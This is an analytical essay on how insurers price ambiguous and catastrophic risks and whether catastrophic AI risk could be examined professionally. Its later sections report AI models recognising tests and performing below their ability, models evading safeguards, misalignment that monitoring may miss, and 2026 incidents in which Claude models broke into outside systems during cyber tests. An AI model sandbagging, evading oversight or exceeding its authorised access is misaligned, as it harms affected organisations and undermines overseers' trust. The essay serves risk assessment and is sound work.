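A cautious insurer has a good reason to charge more when failures are independent but their probability is uncertain. If 100,000 computers each have a known 1% chance of failing, about 1,000 will fail, and at $100 per failure the total cost will be close to $100,000. If the chance is equally likely to be 0.5% or 1.5% for all of them, the total will be close to either $50,000 or $150,000. The average is the same, but insuring many computers no longer makes the total cost predictable.

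That reason disappears when all the computers fail together. The insurer then faces a 1% chance of losing $10 million, whether the probability is known to be 1% or is equally likely to be 0.5% or 1.5%. Under expected utility theory, the standard economic theory of choice under risk, the price should therefore be the same in both cases. The actuaries charged far more when the probability was uncertain. Many people show the same preference for known odds when they bet on the urn with 50 red balls instead of the urn with an undisclosed mix, so the actuaries' years of exams on probability hadn't removed it.

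One of two defences of what the actuaries did is based on the winner's curse. If ten insurers estimate an unclear risk, the one that underestimates it most will probably offer the lowest price and get the business, so each has a reason to add a margin.

The other is that an insurer has to survive. Suppose it can afford to lose $9 million and accepts at most a 1% chance of ruin. If the chance of the $10 million loss is known to be 1%, the insurer is within its limit and can charge about $1 per computer. If the chance might be 2%, it may be over the limit. To be safe, it has to collect the missing $1 million in premiums by charging $10 per computer, ten times as much, even though its best estimate hasn't changed. Dietz and Walker's *Ambiguity and Insurance* (2017) develops a similar formal theory, in which the insurer must keep its probability of ruin low across a range of estimates.

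Hogarth and Kunreuther couldn't tell how many of the actuaries reasoned this way. The questionnaire didn't say how much the insurer could afford to lose, and several respondents complained about that. But 70 of them had written down some of their reasoning:

- Thirty calculated the expected loss and then gave a higher price without explaining the difference.
- Twenty gave the expected loss as their answer.
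- Fifteen multiplied the expected loss by a factor for the risk.
- Five added a margin based on the standard deviation of the losses.

The factors actuaries used to adjust for ambiguity look improvised. One actuary wanted a "20% hedge", another multiplied by 1.25 and called it a confidence factor, and a third divided by 0.7 for a 1% risk and by 0.8 for a 65% risk. Hogarth and Kunreuther found that the literature for actuarial exams gave little guidance on pricing when probabilities are ambiguous. It recommended credibility weighting for small samples, but that method doesn't show how much to add for ambiguity.

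The actuaries were cautious, sometimes sensibly, but they disagreed a good deal about how much caution was enough. They also showed some skill in recognising that a shared flaw was more dangerous than independent failures. Six respondents refused to insure at all. All six had an ambiguous version of the scenario, and in five of those cases the computers would fail together.

### Underwriters and reinsurers

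An actuary recommends a price, but an underwriter usually decides whether to offer the cover and what to charge. Kunreuther and colleagues also reported a survey of underwriters, with 171 replies from 43 companies. In one scenario, an underground chemical tank had a 1% chance of leaking and causing $1 million of damage, for an expected loss of $10,000. On average, the underwriters' answers imply these prices:

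- $17,500 if both the probability and the damage were known
- $24,400 if the damage could range widely around $1 million
- $27,000 if experts disagreed about the probability
- $32,300 if both were uncertain

The pattern was the same for earthquakes and an unnamed danger. But only 19% of the underwriters replied, and only 32 of them priced the tank.

An underwriter may not know that the actuary has already added a margin for ambiguity. If the actuary raises the price by half and the underwriter then does the same, the customer pays 2.25 times the original price. Kunreuther and colleagues suggested that both should disclose their adjustments. Disclosure would be just as useful outside insurance. A director can't tell whether to add a margin to a risk estimate without knowing whether it is the expert's best guess or a deliberately cautious figure.

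The same researchers wrote to 1,390 reinsurance and specialist underwriters, but only 9% sent valid replies, so they added interviews. In the preliminary results, reinsurers would probably offer cover at a higher price if experts disagreed about a probability or the risk was unfamiliar. They tended to refuse at any price if they suspected that the customer was withholding something important, or if they couldn't tell how good the information was. The appointed actuary of a property insurer can express doubts about whether information is complete or reliable by declining to give an opinion, an option that a professional who can only put a number on a risk doesn't have.

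### Experts who disagree

Directors who consult several experts may hear a vague answer from all of them, or precise answers that conflict. *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?* (Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues, 2011) tested whether insurers treat these two cases differently. The 80 respondents worked at US insurance companies, and about two thirds were actuaries. A third had been in their job for less than two years.

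The respondents had to price a year's cover against a fire, flood or hurricane that would cause $100,000 of damage to a home, using advice from two modelling firms. When both firms put the annual chance at 1%, the average premium was $1,281. When both said it was between 0.5% and 2%, the average was $1,596. When one firm confidently said 0.5% and the other confidently said 2%, the average was $1,668.

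Across all three hazards, the difference between what insurers charged under vague advice and under conflicting advice was small enough to be due to chance. When the firms disagreed, insurers charged slightly less for fire and more for floods and hurricanes, but neither the flood nor the hurricane difference was statistically significant. An earlier survey of French actuaries had found an aversion to conflicting advice, so it is still unclear whether insurers treat conflicting advice differently from vague advice.

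The rise from $1,281 is clearer, but may have little to do with ambiguity. The ordinary average of 0.5% and 2% is 1.25%, so an insurer who used that average and added the usual margin would charge 25% more, which is almost exactly what happened with vague advice. Cabantous and colleagues had chosen the two figures so that their geometric mean, the square root of their product, was 1%. They also tested the ordinary average and still found larger margins under ambiguity, but they calculated the average expected loss as $1,125 when it should have been $1,250. With the correct figure, the mean premium was about 1.63 times the expected loss when the probability was known, 1.69 times when the advice was vague and 1.66 times when it conflicted, which leaves hardly any extra caution. The warranty study doesn't have this problem, because the actuaries were given their best estimate.

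The respondents also had sensible expectations about when experts should agree. When both firms gave exactly 1% for a house fire, only 15% of respondents found this unusual, compared with 52% for a hurricane. All of them considered the firms competent when they agreed about fire, but only 60% did when the firms disagreed. For hurricanes, disagreement made almost no difference. Insurers have plenty of data on house fires, so two good firms ought to agree about them, but they may well disagree about hurricanes. A professional body could teach and examine the skill of knowing how much precision to expect from an expert.

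### Hurricanes and catastrophe models

None of the surveys tested whether anyone could estimate the probability of a disaster. Insurers had to do that for hurricanes, and before 1992 most did it badly. They had claims from past storms, but very few from severe storms in built-up areas. Actuaries took the losses from historical storms and scaled them up for new buildings and higher property values. Some insurers tracked how much they had insured on the coast by putting pushpins in a map, according to Business Insurance's *Deadly windstorm Hurricane Andrew* (2022). The Actuary's *Insights* reports that one rule of thumb was to double the largest loss on record.

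A catastrophe model replaces past claims with a simulation. The Society of Actuaries Research Institute (2026) describes four parts, which work roughly as follows for a hurricane:

1. **Hazard.** The model generates thousands of possible storms, with their paths and wind speeds. Their frequency and strength come from weather records and physics.
2. **Exposure.** A database lists every insured building, including its location, value and construction.
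3. **Vulnerability.** For each type of building, a curve gives the share of its value that a given wind speed would destroy. Engineers estimate these curves from tests and from damage in earlier storms.
4. **Financial loss.** The model applies deductibles, policy limits and reinsurance to work out what the insurer would pay.

Suppose a simulated storm brings 140-mile-an-hour winds to a suburb where the insurer covers 2,000 houses worth $300,000 each. If such winds destroy 30% of a house's value, the damage is $90,000 per house. After a $5,000 deductible, the insurer pays $85,000 per house, or $170 million in total. The model repeats this calculation for every storm in, say, 10,000 simulated years, and ranks the years by loss. The loss in the 50th worst year has a 1-in-200 chance of being equaled or exceeded in any one year.

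A catastrophe model can draw on separate evidence for each of its parts, rather than relying only on past claims. A storm that crossed an almost empty coast a century ago produced few claims, but its wind speed still helps modelers simulate storms. An engineer can study how a roof fails without waiting for a hurricane to hit a city. However, simulating 10,000 years of storms adds no new observations. Running more simulated years reduces random error but doesn't correct a wrong assumption about how often severe storms form.

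Karen Clark founded Applied Insurance Research in 1987 to build such models. It had about 30 clients, mostly reinsurers in London, when Hurricane Andrew hit Florida south of Miami on 24 August 1992. Clark ran the storm through the model and faxed them an estimate of $13 billion for the industry's losses. One client bet her five pounds that they would not exceed $6 billion, as she recalled in Insurance Journal's *‘The Phones Started Ringing Right Away’* (2022). Many insurers had come to believe that a hurricane could cost them at most $7 billion, according to Insurance & Technology.

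Hurricane Andrew's final insured losses were about $15.5 billion. At least eleven insurers failed, and Fortune's *A new way to bet on disasters* (1997) reports that State Farm had to rescue its home insurance subsidiary after a $4 billion loss. After the storm, insurers that had seen no need for catastrophe models wanted them. In November 1992, Clark told actuaries in *Hurricane Andrew's Message to Insurers* (1992) that the damage should not have surprised anyone and that Andrew was far from the worst storm they could expect.

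The $13 billion estimate was about 16% too low, which is impressive when other early estimates were around half that or less. But Clark made it after the storm had come ashore, when its path and strength were known. Andrew therefore tested the model's exposure and vulnerability figures. It gave very little evidence about whether the model had the right annual probability for such a storm, which one storm can't confirm. Insurers need that probability to set prices and decide how much capital to hold.

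The models looked less reliable after seven major hurricanes struck the United States in 2004 and 2005. Some modelling firms and insurers then revised their models, according to Cabantous and colleagues. If the earlier estimates of hurricane frequency had been well established, two bad seasons would not have changed them much. PropertyCasualty360's *Are insurers prepared for Hurricane Andrew II* (2016) warned that insurers had grown too comfortable with the models' estimates of their largest probable losses, and that these estimates often gave a false sense of security. The article was promoting a newer method, so it may exaggerate the problem. But *Catastrophe Models and Insurance Decision Making Under Ambiguity* makes the related point that the usual pricing methods leave out the uncertainty in the models themselves.

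The insurance industry's survival depends as much on limiting losses as on the quality of the models' estimates. Insurers could cap the number of houses they covered in one area, buy reinsurance and raise deductibles. After Hurricane Andrew, Florida also created a state catastrophe fund that takes on part of insurers' hurricane losses, according to Insurance Journal's *When Andrew Returns* (2026).

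### Nuclear reactors

When the United States opened nuclear power to private companies in the 1950s, insurers had no commercial accidents to learn from. Electricity companies were reluctant to build reactors without affordable insurance. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 overcame their reluctance by requiring them to carry insurance and providing government money for losses above that coverage. In return, insurers pooled their resources so that no single company would bear a large share of the losses from an accident.

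The pools offered $60 million of liability cover per reactor, and the government promised another $500 million. A government study that year had estimated that the worst accident could cause up to $7 billion in property damage, so the insurers were covering less than 1% of it. They had capped their own loss at an amount they could afford, whatever an accident cost.

A cap on payouts makes the insurer's job much easier. Suppose an accident has a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening in a given year, and nobody knows whether it would cost $1 billion or $100 billion. For the public, the expected cost is either $1 million or $100 million a year. For an insurer with a $60 million cap, it is $60,000 in both cases. The insurer has to judge how often serious accidents happen, but can ignore how bad the worst ones might be.

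*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes how the American nuclear insurance pool sets prices. Engineers inspect each site and give it a rating, which can add a surcharge to the basic premium. The ratings agree fairly well with the nuclear regulator's reports and with a safety index that the industry usually keeps private. This is some evidence that the inspectors can tell better-run plants from worse ones, which doesn't require knowing the absolute probability of a meltdown.

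Engineers had also estimated that probability by breaking an accident into steps and multiplying the chances of each. The method is very sensitive to failures with a shared cause. If a reactor has three backup pumps and each fails independently once in 100 attempts, all three will fail together about once in a million attempts. If a flood or a maintenance error also disables all three once in 10,000 attempts, failure of all three becomes about 100 times more likely.

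In 1975 the Rasmussen report, a study for the US government, put the chance of serious core damage at 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. A 1981 study worked backwards from insurance premiums and concluded that insurers were assuming about 1 in 400, which is 50 times higher. For 100 reactors, that changes the expected rate from one accident every 200 years to one every four years. According to Trout, a review of actual events in 1992 found that the insurers' estimate had been closer.

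This is the best case for professional judgment without claims data, but it has three weaknesses. First, by 1981 insurers were judging a danger that had already occurred, because a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania had partly melted down in 1979.

Second, a premium can overstate the insurer's own estimate of the probability. Insurers in the surveys charged well above their expected loss when a probability was ambiguous. If the nuclear pool charged three times its expected loss, its real estimate would have been about 1 in 1,200, and part of its apparent accuracy would have come from caution that happened to move the implied probability in the right direction.

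Third, American reactors have since run for roughly 4,000 reactor-years without another meltdown. A rate of 1 in 400 would imply about ten. Reactors probably became safer after 1979, so this doesn't prove that the insurers were wrong at the time, but their figure would have overestimated the risk in the decades that followed.

The pool has been profitable, and its members now pass less of the risk to reinsurers, which suggests they trust their own judgment more. But after adjusting for inflation, they offer hardly more cover than they did in 1957.

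### Terrorism and cyber attacks

Before September 2001, American insurers generally included terrorism in standard commercial policies at no extra charge. They had hardly reacted to earlier attacks, in the United States and elsewhere, that cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The attacks of 11 September cost them $32.5 billion. Insurers had not estimated the risk of terrorism at all, whereas before Hurricane Andrew they had charged for hurricane risk but underestimated it.

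Insurers and reinsurers then excluded terrorism from many policies or charged far more to cover it. At O'Hare airport in Chicago, the price per dollar of cover rose more than 275-fold. The danger can't have grown that much in a few months. Insurers had ignored terrorism when they set the old price, and they set the new one after losing a lot of capital, with no idea what would happen next. In 2002 Congress agreed to pay part of the losses from future attacks, which again limited what private insurers could lose.

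Companies now sell models of terrorism risk. Engineers can calculate the damage a bomb of a given size would do to an office building, much as they can for wind. But they can't use physics to calculate how often someone will plant one, so the modellers have to ask security experts which targets attackers would choose and how likely they are to succeed. Unlike hurricanes, attackers can also respond to new defences by choosing a less protected target. Trout reports that underwriters have great doubts about the models but consider them better than nothing.

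Events have barely tested these estimates. In the 20 years after the 2001 attacks, no attack caused insured losses on a similar scale, but that is only weak evidence about the true rate of such attacks, as with an expert's 30 quiet years.

Cyber insurers have more loss data, because small attacks are common. In 2017 a malicious program called NotPetya spread around the world and cost insurers about $3 billion. American insurers still paid out only 32% of their cyber premiums that year. Trout takes this and later results as evidence that insurers have priced catastrophic cyber risk fairly well overall, though not necessarily for each customer.

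That conclusion seems too generous. By Trout's standard, a payout below 40% suggests that insurers are overcharging. Insurers also exclude many catastrophic scenarios or cap what they will pay, so their profits are weak evidence of how well they understand those scenarios. The worst attack may also not have happened yet. A 2023 estimate puts the insured loss from a 1-in-250-year attack on the United States at $30 billion, ten times the cost of NotPetya. Good results before such an attack resemble the record of Taleb's trader, who makes a dollar almost every day. Trout also works for a company that insures AI, and so has an interest in showing that insurers can handle new dangers.

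Payouts did rise sharply in 2020 and 2021. Trout attributes this to the Covid-19 pandemic, when criminals exploited anxious people working from home, and counts it as a failure to foresee a pandemic rather than a failure to price cyber risk. But much of a cyber insurer's job is to anticipate criminals finding new opportunities.

Many property insurers believed that their business interruption policies excluded losses from the pandemic, but some courts disagreed. Equitable Life had made a similar mistake when it relied on its own reading of its guarantees. If an insurer excludes a danger because it can't estimate the risk, it still has to estimate the chance that a court will reject the exclusion.

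### When judgment without claims data has worked

Judgment has worked best where professionals could break the danger into parts and check most of them separately. Hurricane modellers could test their figures for wind damage every time a storm came ashore, and nuclear inspectors could compare one plant with another. Both groups were weakest at judging how often the worst events would happen, which they couldn't check. Terrorism modellers were weaker still at this, because the frequency of attacks depends on people who change their plans.

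Someone also has to decide that a danger should be modeled. Life insurers had included pandemics in their models, partly because capital rules required it, and they came through Covid-19 fairly well. Business interruption insurers had not planned for long lockdowns and lost heavily. Both kinds of company employ actuaries, so the credential alone can't explain the difference. A regulator that names a danger and requires companies to estimate it may achieve more than another exam on how to estimate it.

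Meteorologists, engineers and security experts, rather than actuaries, often produced the estimates of hazard and damage, and actuaries would have had little to work with without these estimates. Actuaries checked whether the model suited the purpose, combined its results with the insurer's other risks, and added a margin for what nobody knew. Those tasks require training, and the actuarial standards on models and catastrophe modelling apply to them.

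Most of all, insurers used caps, exclusions and government backstops to limit what a bad estimate could cost them. They had no such limits on terrorism coverage before 2001, and the September 11 attacks cost them tens of billions of dollars. These limits protect the insurer but don't reduce anyone else's losses. The operator of a reactor, or the official who licenses it, has to judge the whole accident, including the losses above the cap. Insurers' record is much weaker evidence that anyone can do that, because insurers have mostly declined to try.

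## Is there a body of knowledge on catastrophic AI risk to examine?

Specialists agree on enough about catastrophic AI risk to support an exam on methods and common mistakes. They don't agree on how likely a catastrophe is, and nobody can check an estimate against past cases. An exam could therefore show that a candidate reasons carefully about the evidence, but not yet that the candidate's conclusions are more accurate than anyone else's.

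### What an exam needs

A professional body can set a useful exam on a subject if:

- most specialists accept the content
- different markers would give the same answer similar marks
- people who do well in the exam also tend to do better work later
- the body can update the syllabus before it goes out of date

The third condition is untested for catastrophic AI risk. Researchers have no established exam whose candidates they could follow, and a career without a catastrophe would be weak evidence about any candidate's judgment. Within a year or two, they could test something narrower, such as whether people with high marks better predict how the next models will perform in safety tests.

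The fourth condition is hard to meet because AI changes quickly. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete on their own doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, it grows eightfold between GARP's annual syllabus revisions, and would have grown 64-fold in the two years regulators spent evaluating the Society of Actuaries' insurance curriculum. Examiners would have to focus on principles that outlast particular models, such as why a test that finds no problems can be weak evidence of safety.

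### Dangerous-capability evaluations

In a dangerous-capability evaluation, testers check whether a model can do something that could contribute to a catastrophe, such as breaking into a computer network. Specialists broadly agree that a model that completes the task has the ability. A failure is harder to interpret, because the testers may not have found the right way to ask, or the model may have recognised the test and performed below its ability.

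An examiner can turn this into a question with one right answer. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous. A safe model passes the test 95% of the time, and a dangerous one passes 60% of the time. After a pass, the chance that the model is dangerous is

(0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.95)

or about 6.6%. If a dangerous model passed only 5% of the time, the answer would be about 0.6%. Any competent marker can check this arithmetic, but specialists disagree about the inputs. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, lists among the limitations of its August 2026 risk report that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

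They also disagree about how to infer real harm from a test score. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) discusses a 2024 exercise in which researchers played terrorists planning a biological attack. Access to a language model made little difference to their plans. Carpenter and colleagues ask whether the same teams would later have found a deadlier weapon or other ways to use the model. A newer model might also have helped them more.

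Even experts who have seen a company's private data can struggle to interpret it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but says those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so an outside examiner couldn't use it to write a model answer.

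### Threat modelling

A threat model describes the steps by which a harm could come about and what might stop it at each one. Engineers and security specialists have long worked this way. The basic method is widely accepted, but people disagree about whether anyone can list all the important threats.

Anthropic's August report covers misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers didn't intend), automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026) points out that this list isn't exhaustive and that Anthropic formalised only the part on misalignment. Anthropic's argument about misalignment includes a separate claim that its threat modelling is sufficient. Carpenter and colleagues believe no one can anticipate every route to extreme harm.

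A marker can check whether each step in a candidate's threat model follows from the one before and whether the proposed safeguards would apply to it. A real failure would make a good question. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (The Next Web, 2026) describes one that lasted eleven months. An examiner could give candidates a list of a model's users and the safeguards on each access route, and ask which route has no filter. That question has a definite answer, and being able to find it would make a director more useful. But a marker can't penalize a candidate for missing a danger that the marker has also missed.

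### Probability estimates

Forecasters have good ways to score probabilities when they can find out what happened. The Brier score, for example, squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose one candidate puts the chance of a disaster this year at 0.5% and another puts it at 2%. If no disaster happens, their scores are 0.000025 and 0.0004. The gap is so small that chance differences on a few ordinary questions would outweigh it.

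An examiner can get around this by asking each candidate about a hundred events whose outcomes are known or soon will be. Of the events that a well-calibrated candidate considers 90% likely, about 90% should happen. This is Knight's method of grouping one person's judgments across different subjects. The exam tests a real skill, but specialists don't know how well it carries over to judging unprecedented catastrophes.

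Good forecasters and subject specialists can disagree widely about the probability of an AI catastrophe. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%. That was about eight times the median for forecasters with strong records on short-term questions, and an examiner has no sound basis for marking either estimate wrong.

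Companies often avoid numbers. Anthropic raised its rating of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" in February 2026 to "low" in August. Without a probability range for each term, nobody can score the ratings. Two directors may also agree that a risk is "low" when one means 1 in 100 and the other means 1 in 100,000.

### Marking the answer "low"

Anthropic's rating of misalignment risk would make a good exam question, partly because METR has published a review of it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports the rating with eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from known kinds of misalignment.

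In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They described their review as relatively lightweight and based it only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but did neither.

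Suppose an examiner gives candidates a simplified version with invented numbers. A company estimates a 2% chance that its model is severely misaligned without anyone knowing. If the model is misaligned in this way, there is a 5% chance that it is capable of causing a catastrophe. If it is capable and tries, there is a 40% chance that the safeguards fail. The company multiplies these and gets 0.04%, or 1 in 2,500. Candidates must say whether the board should accept the conclusion and what would change their answer.

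A marker could reward several observations:

- The low result depends heavily on the 5%. If the next model raises that figure to 50%, the risk rises to 1 in 250, so the board shouldn't carry the conclusion over to a more capable model.
- If the company's tests can't rule out misalignment, the 2% isn't well supported. At 20%, the risk with the more capable model would be 1 in 25.
- A model capable of causing a catastrophe may also be better at evading safeguards. The 40% must therefore apply to such a model, not to the weaker ones on which the company tested its safeguards.
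- The candidate should ask to see the evidence behind each figure, including anything the company has withheld.

In the real case, examples that Anthropic left out of the public report led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A candidate who read only the public version could reasonably have trusted the monitoring more than METR did.

The marker still couldn't tell whether 2% or 20% was right. One candidate might recommend releasing the model and another delaying it, and both could earn full marks. Actuarial examiners already accept this when they mark recommendations about a fictional reinsurer. This is a reasonable way to test whether someone understands what a conclusion depends on, but a board couldn't infer from the certificate that one holder's "low" was more likely to be right than another's "high".

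METR's reviews also offer a starting point for a marking scheme. *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) assesses the adequacy of the information and the rigour of the analysis under separate headings. *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which covers the February report, found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. An examiner could likewise mark the conclusion and the argument separately, or give no marks for the conclusion at all.

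A professional body could test whether the marking was reliable by having two groups of specialists grade the same fifty answers without seeing each other's marks. It would also need cases from more than one company. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is a possible source, since METR assessed the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in a single exercise.

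### Estimating losses from imagined events

Carpenter and colleagues propose a way to estimate catastrophic losses before any have occurred. They start from an exercise that the US government already runs for terrorism, in which insurers estimate what an imaginary attack would cost them. In one case the government described a type of attack that has never happened, a car bomb that spreads radioactive material over part of Atlanta, and specified the time, street corner and wind direction.

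They divide catastrophes into those nobody has imagined, those someone has imagined but that haven't happened, and those that have happened. The aim is to move events out of the first group before they occur:

1. An agency writes a detailed story of one catastrophe, including who does what and how the harm follows.
2. A separate group of underwriters estimates how likely it is and how much it would cost.
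3. The agency combines these figures with estimates for events that have already happened, and publishes the story and the result.
4. It writes another story and repeats the process for as long as the expected benefit of another round exceeds the cost.

Leaving aside gradual changes in risk, the estimated annual loss is the sum, over all the observed and imagined events, of

λ × ξ

where λ is how often an event is expected each year and ξ is its average cost.

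Suppose the catastrophes that have already happened cost an average of $50 million a year. The agency then imagines another that has a 1-in-500 chance of happening each year and would cost $20 billion. This adds $40 million to the expected annual cost, for a total of $90 million. If an analyst who doesn't use the process has a probability π of thinking of that event anyway, the analyst will leave out an average of (1 − π) × λ × ξ, where λ is the event's annual chance and ξ is its cost. With π at 25%, that is $30 million a year.

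This result depends on the underwriters' estimates being roughly right. The basic version of the model allows for errors in the estimated cost but assumes that they average out to zero. Suppose the underwriters put the chance at 1 in 50 when it is really 1 in 500. They would add $400 million a year, which is $360 million too much. An analyst who ignored the event would be only $40 million too low. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that no reality check exists until a catastrophe happens. The terrorism exercise doesn't help much with this, because insurers mainly have to give the cost of an attack, not its probability.

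They do consider the danger of exaggeration. In their proposal, the people who write the stories don't estimate the probabilities, so sceptical underwriters can assign a very low probability to a vivid but implausible story. This seems sensible, although a sceptic can also be wrong. Before the September 2001 attacks, a sceptical underwriter might well have dismissed a story about an attack on that scale.

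Carpenter and colleagues list other limitations. Catastrophes may come in clusters, but the model treats them as independent. Writers may favour dramatic stories or ones that resemble past events. A misaligned AI system might learn which scenarios people had prepared for and choose something else, so some of the stories might have to stay secret. Analysts who have imagined many catastrophes may also underestimate what they have missed.

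The most useful idea for certification is to separate writing scenarios from estimating their probability. An examiner could ask candidates to write a scenario and award marks for a plausible chain of causes and for identifying a point where someone could have prevented the harm. Carpenter and colleagues want their stories to include such points because they help people plan a response. Such a question would test imagination better than a multiple-choice exam can, but probability estimates would be as hard to mark as before.

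### Could insurers do the estimating?

Trout argues that compulsory insurance would give insurers a financial reason to judge these risks well. An AI developer may take too little care because it couldn't pay for a disaster larger than its assets, because it is racing competitors, or because its founders are overconfident. An insurer that would have to pay can demand precautions and charge more for dangerous behaviour. But insurance also reduces a company's reason to prevent losses, since it no longer bears them itself, a problem known as moral hazard. Trout therefore supports insurance only where the insurer's influence is likely to outweigh the moral hazard.

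The proposal would require a few leading developers to buy at least about $2 billion of cover for specified catastrophes from a financially strong insurer that isn't the developer's own subsidiary. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects some to offer a few hundred million dollars of cover for a premium of 6–10% of the maximum payout. Probably no insurer would sell cover above about $500 million. The developers would then have to form a jointly owned insurer, or the government could make existing insurers share the risk.

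Insurers have done worst with dangers they hadn't considered, such as terrorism before 2001. That is a good reason to combine compulsory insurance with scenario writing, as Trout recommends.

The main objection comes from the legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who argue that insurers have struggled to tell which companies are good cyber risks and would find AI developers even harder to assess. Trout replies that insurers can still require particular precautions and set prices by easily checked facts, such as the size of a company's operations. This reply is only partly convincing. Pricing by size gives a company a reason to do less, but not to do the same work more safely, and insurers can require the right precautions only if they know which ones those are.

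Critics also worry that insurers would lobby to limit their clients' liability, or that private oversight would keep governments from developing their own expertise. Trout answers the first concern by citing a study that found surprisingly little evidence that insurers influenced earlier liability reforms. Trout answers the second by noting that insurers sometimes develop standards that governments later adopt, as happened with airbags.

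The payout limit is a more serious problem for judging catastrophe. US agencies value preventing a death at roughly $10 million, so a million deaths would be a loss of about $10 trillion, of which a $2 billion policy would cover 0.02%. Trout answers that a larger limit might not make a company much more careful, because it has only so many precautions available. That may be true, but this insurer, like the insurers of nuclear reactors, would have no financial reason to judge how bad the worst accidents could be.

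Insurers are closer to a usable method for smaller AI losses. Trout and colleagues think the industry could offer businesses billions of dollars of cover for AI agents by 2030 if it cooperates. They suggest using a system's test scores in pricing as a partial substitute for claims data. For society-wide disasters, they recommend other arrangements, such as a developers' mutual and government backstops. Trout has a commercial interest in this, though the co-authors include academics and staff of AI developers.

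The insurance literature already contains material an examiner could use. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses insurers' public statements to compare 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. It identifies dependence on shared models as the clearest new problem, because one fault can cause losses at many companies at once. According to Trout and colleagues, three providers account for more than 80% of deployments. If 800 of an insurer's 1,000 clients were split equally among three providers, one provider's failure could produce about 267 claims at the same time. An actuary could learn to look for this shared dependence without forming a view on human extinction.

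### Are the 2026 incidents near misses?

In 2026, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute disclosed several incidents in which Claude models had affected real people or organisations during cybersecurity tests, in some cases by breaking into outside systems. A near miss is an event that could have become a disaster but didn't. These incidents were real breaches or other unauthorised actions, so they count as losses or failures in ordinary cybersecurity, and as near misses only in relation to a much larger disaster.

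An insurer would want to know how often they happen. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives a count for one model in the institute's tests, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives counts from the company's searches of its own records. They lead to very different rates:

| Source of the count | Incidents | Runs or transcripts | Rate |
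|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute's tests of one model | 9 | 43 | about 1 in 5 |
| Anthropic's first search | 3 | 141,000 | 1 in 47,000 |
| Anthropic's wider search | 4 | 481 million | 1 in 120 million |

These figures don't measure how likely an AI agent in ordinary use is to break into something. The institute deliberately gave the model internet access. In Anthropic's four cases, testers told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to it. In all of these tests, the models ran without their usual cyber safeguards. The wider search also included huge numbers of transcripts from other kinds of work, many of which probably offered no opportunity for a break-in.

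The count also depends on how thoroughly someone searches. Anthropic's first search missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth incident. The wider search found nothing else as severe. Next year's count may change for reasons that have little to do with the models, since the institute no longer gives them internet access by default in its cyber tests.

To use incidents to estimate the risk of catastrophe, an analyst has to multiply their frequency by the chance that any one of them leads to a catastrophe. If there are four incidents a year and each has a 1-in-1,000 chance, the annual risk is about 1 in 250. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, the annual risk is about 1 in 25,000. The analyst can use past incidents to estimate the frequency, but they provide very little evidence about the chance that one leads to a catastrophe, which matters just as much.

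They would still be useful in an exam. Candidates could explain what failed, distinguish the testers' mistakes from the model's behaviour, and choose the right denominator for a rate. Specialists may disagree about what the behaviour shows about a model's aims, but a marker could easily tell whether a candidate had confused 1 in 5 with 1 in 120 million.

### What actuarial bodies cover

Actuarial bodies have written mainly about AI as a tool for actuaries. Their guidance covers subjects such as biased data, results that are hard to explain and the duty to check a model's output. Existing standards on models apply to much of this work. But an actuary could follow all of that guidance without considering whether an AI system might cause mass deaths.

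The people designing AI insurance don't seem to expect actuarial societies to fill the gap. Trout and colleagues assign tasks to insurers, reinsurers, risk modellers, standards bodies and regulators, including developing formal AI catastrophe scenarios, but their table of recommendations lists no actuarial societies. They also warn that conventional actuarial models will lag behind the technology.

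An actuarial society could still contribute, because its members know how to document assumptions, combine weak evidence with a prior and spot losses that would happen together. To write the rest of the syllabus, it would need people who test AI models, much as insurers needed meteorologists and engineers to model hurricanes.

### When AI can pass the exam

By late 2025, leading AI models were passing mock versions of all three levels of the CFA exams for investment professionals, including the written answers. The FRM and the early actuarial exams test similar textbook knowledge and calculation, so current models could probably pass them too.

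The exams still have some use for testing people. A model may have seen very similar questions during training, and its score isn't evidence of the same wider abilities as a person's score. Someone who passes after hundreds of hours of study has also shown persistence, and has probably learned to recognise mistakes that an untrained person would miss.

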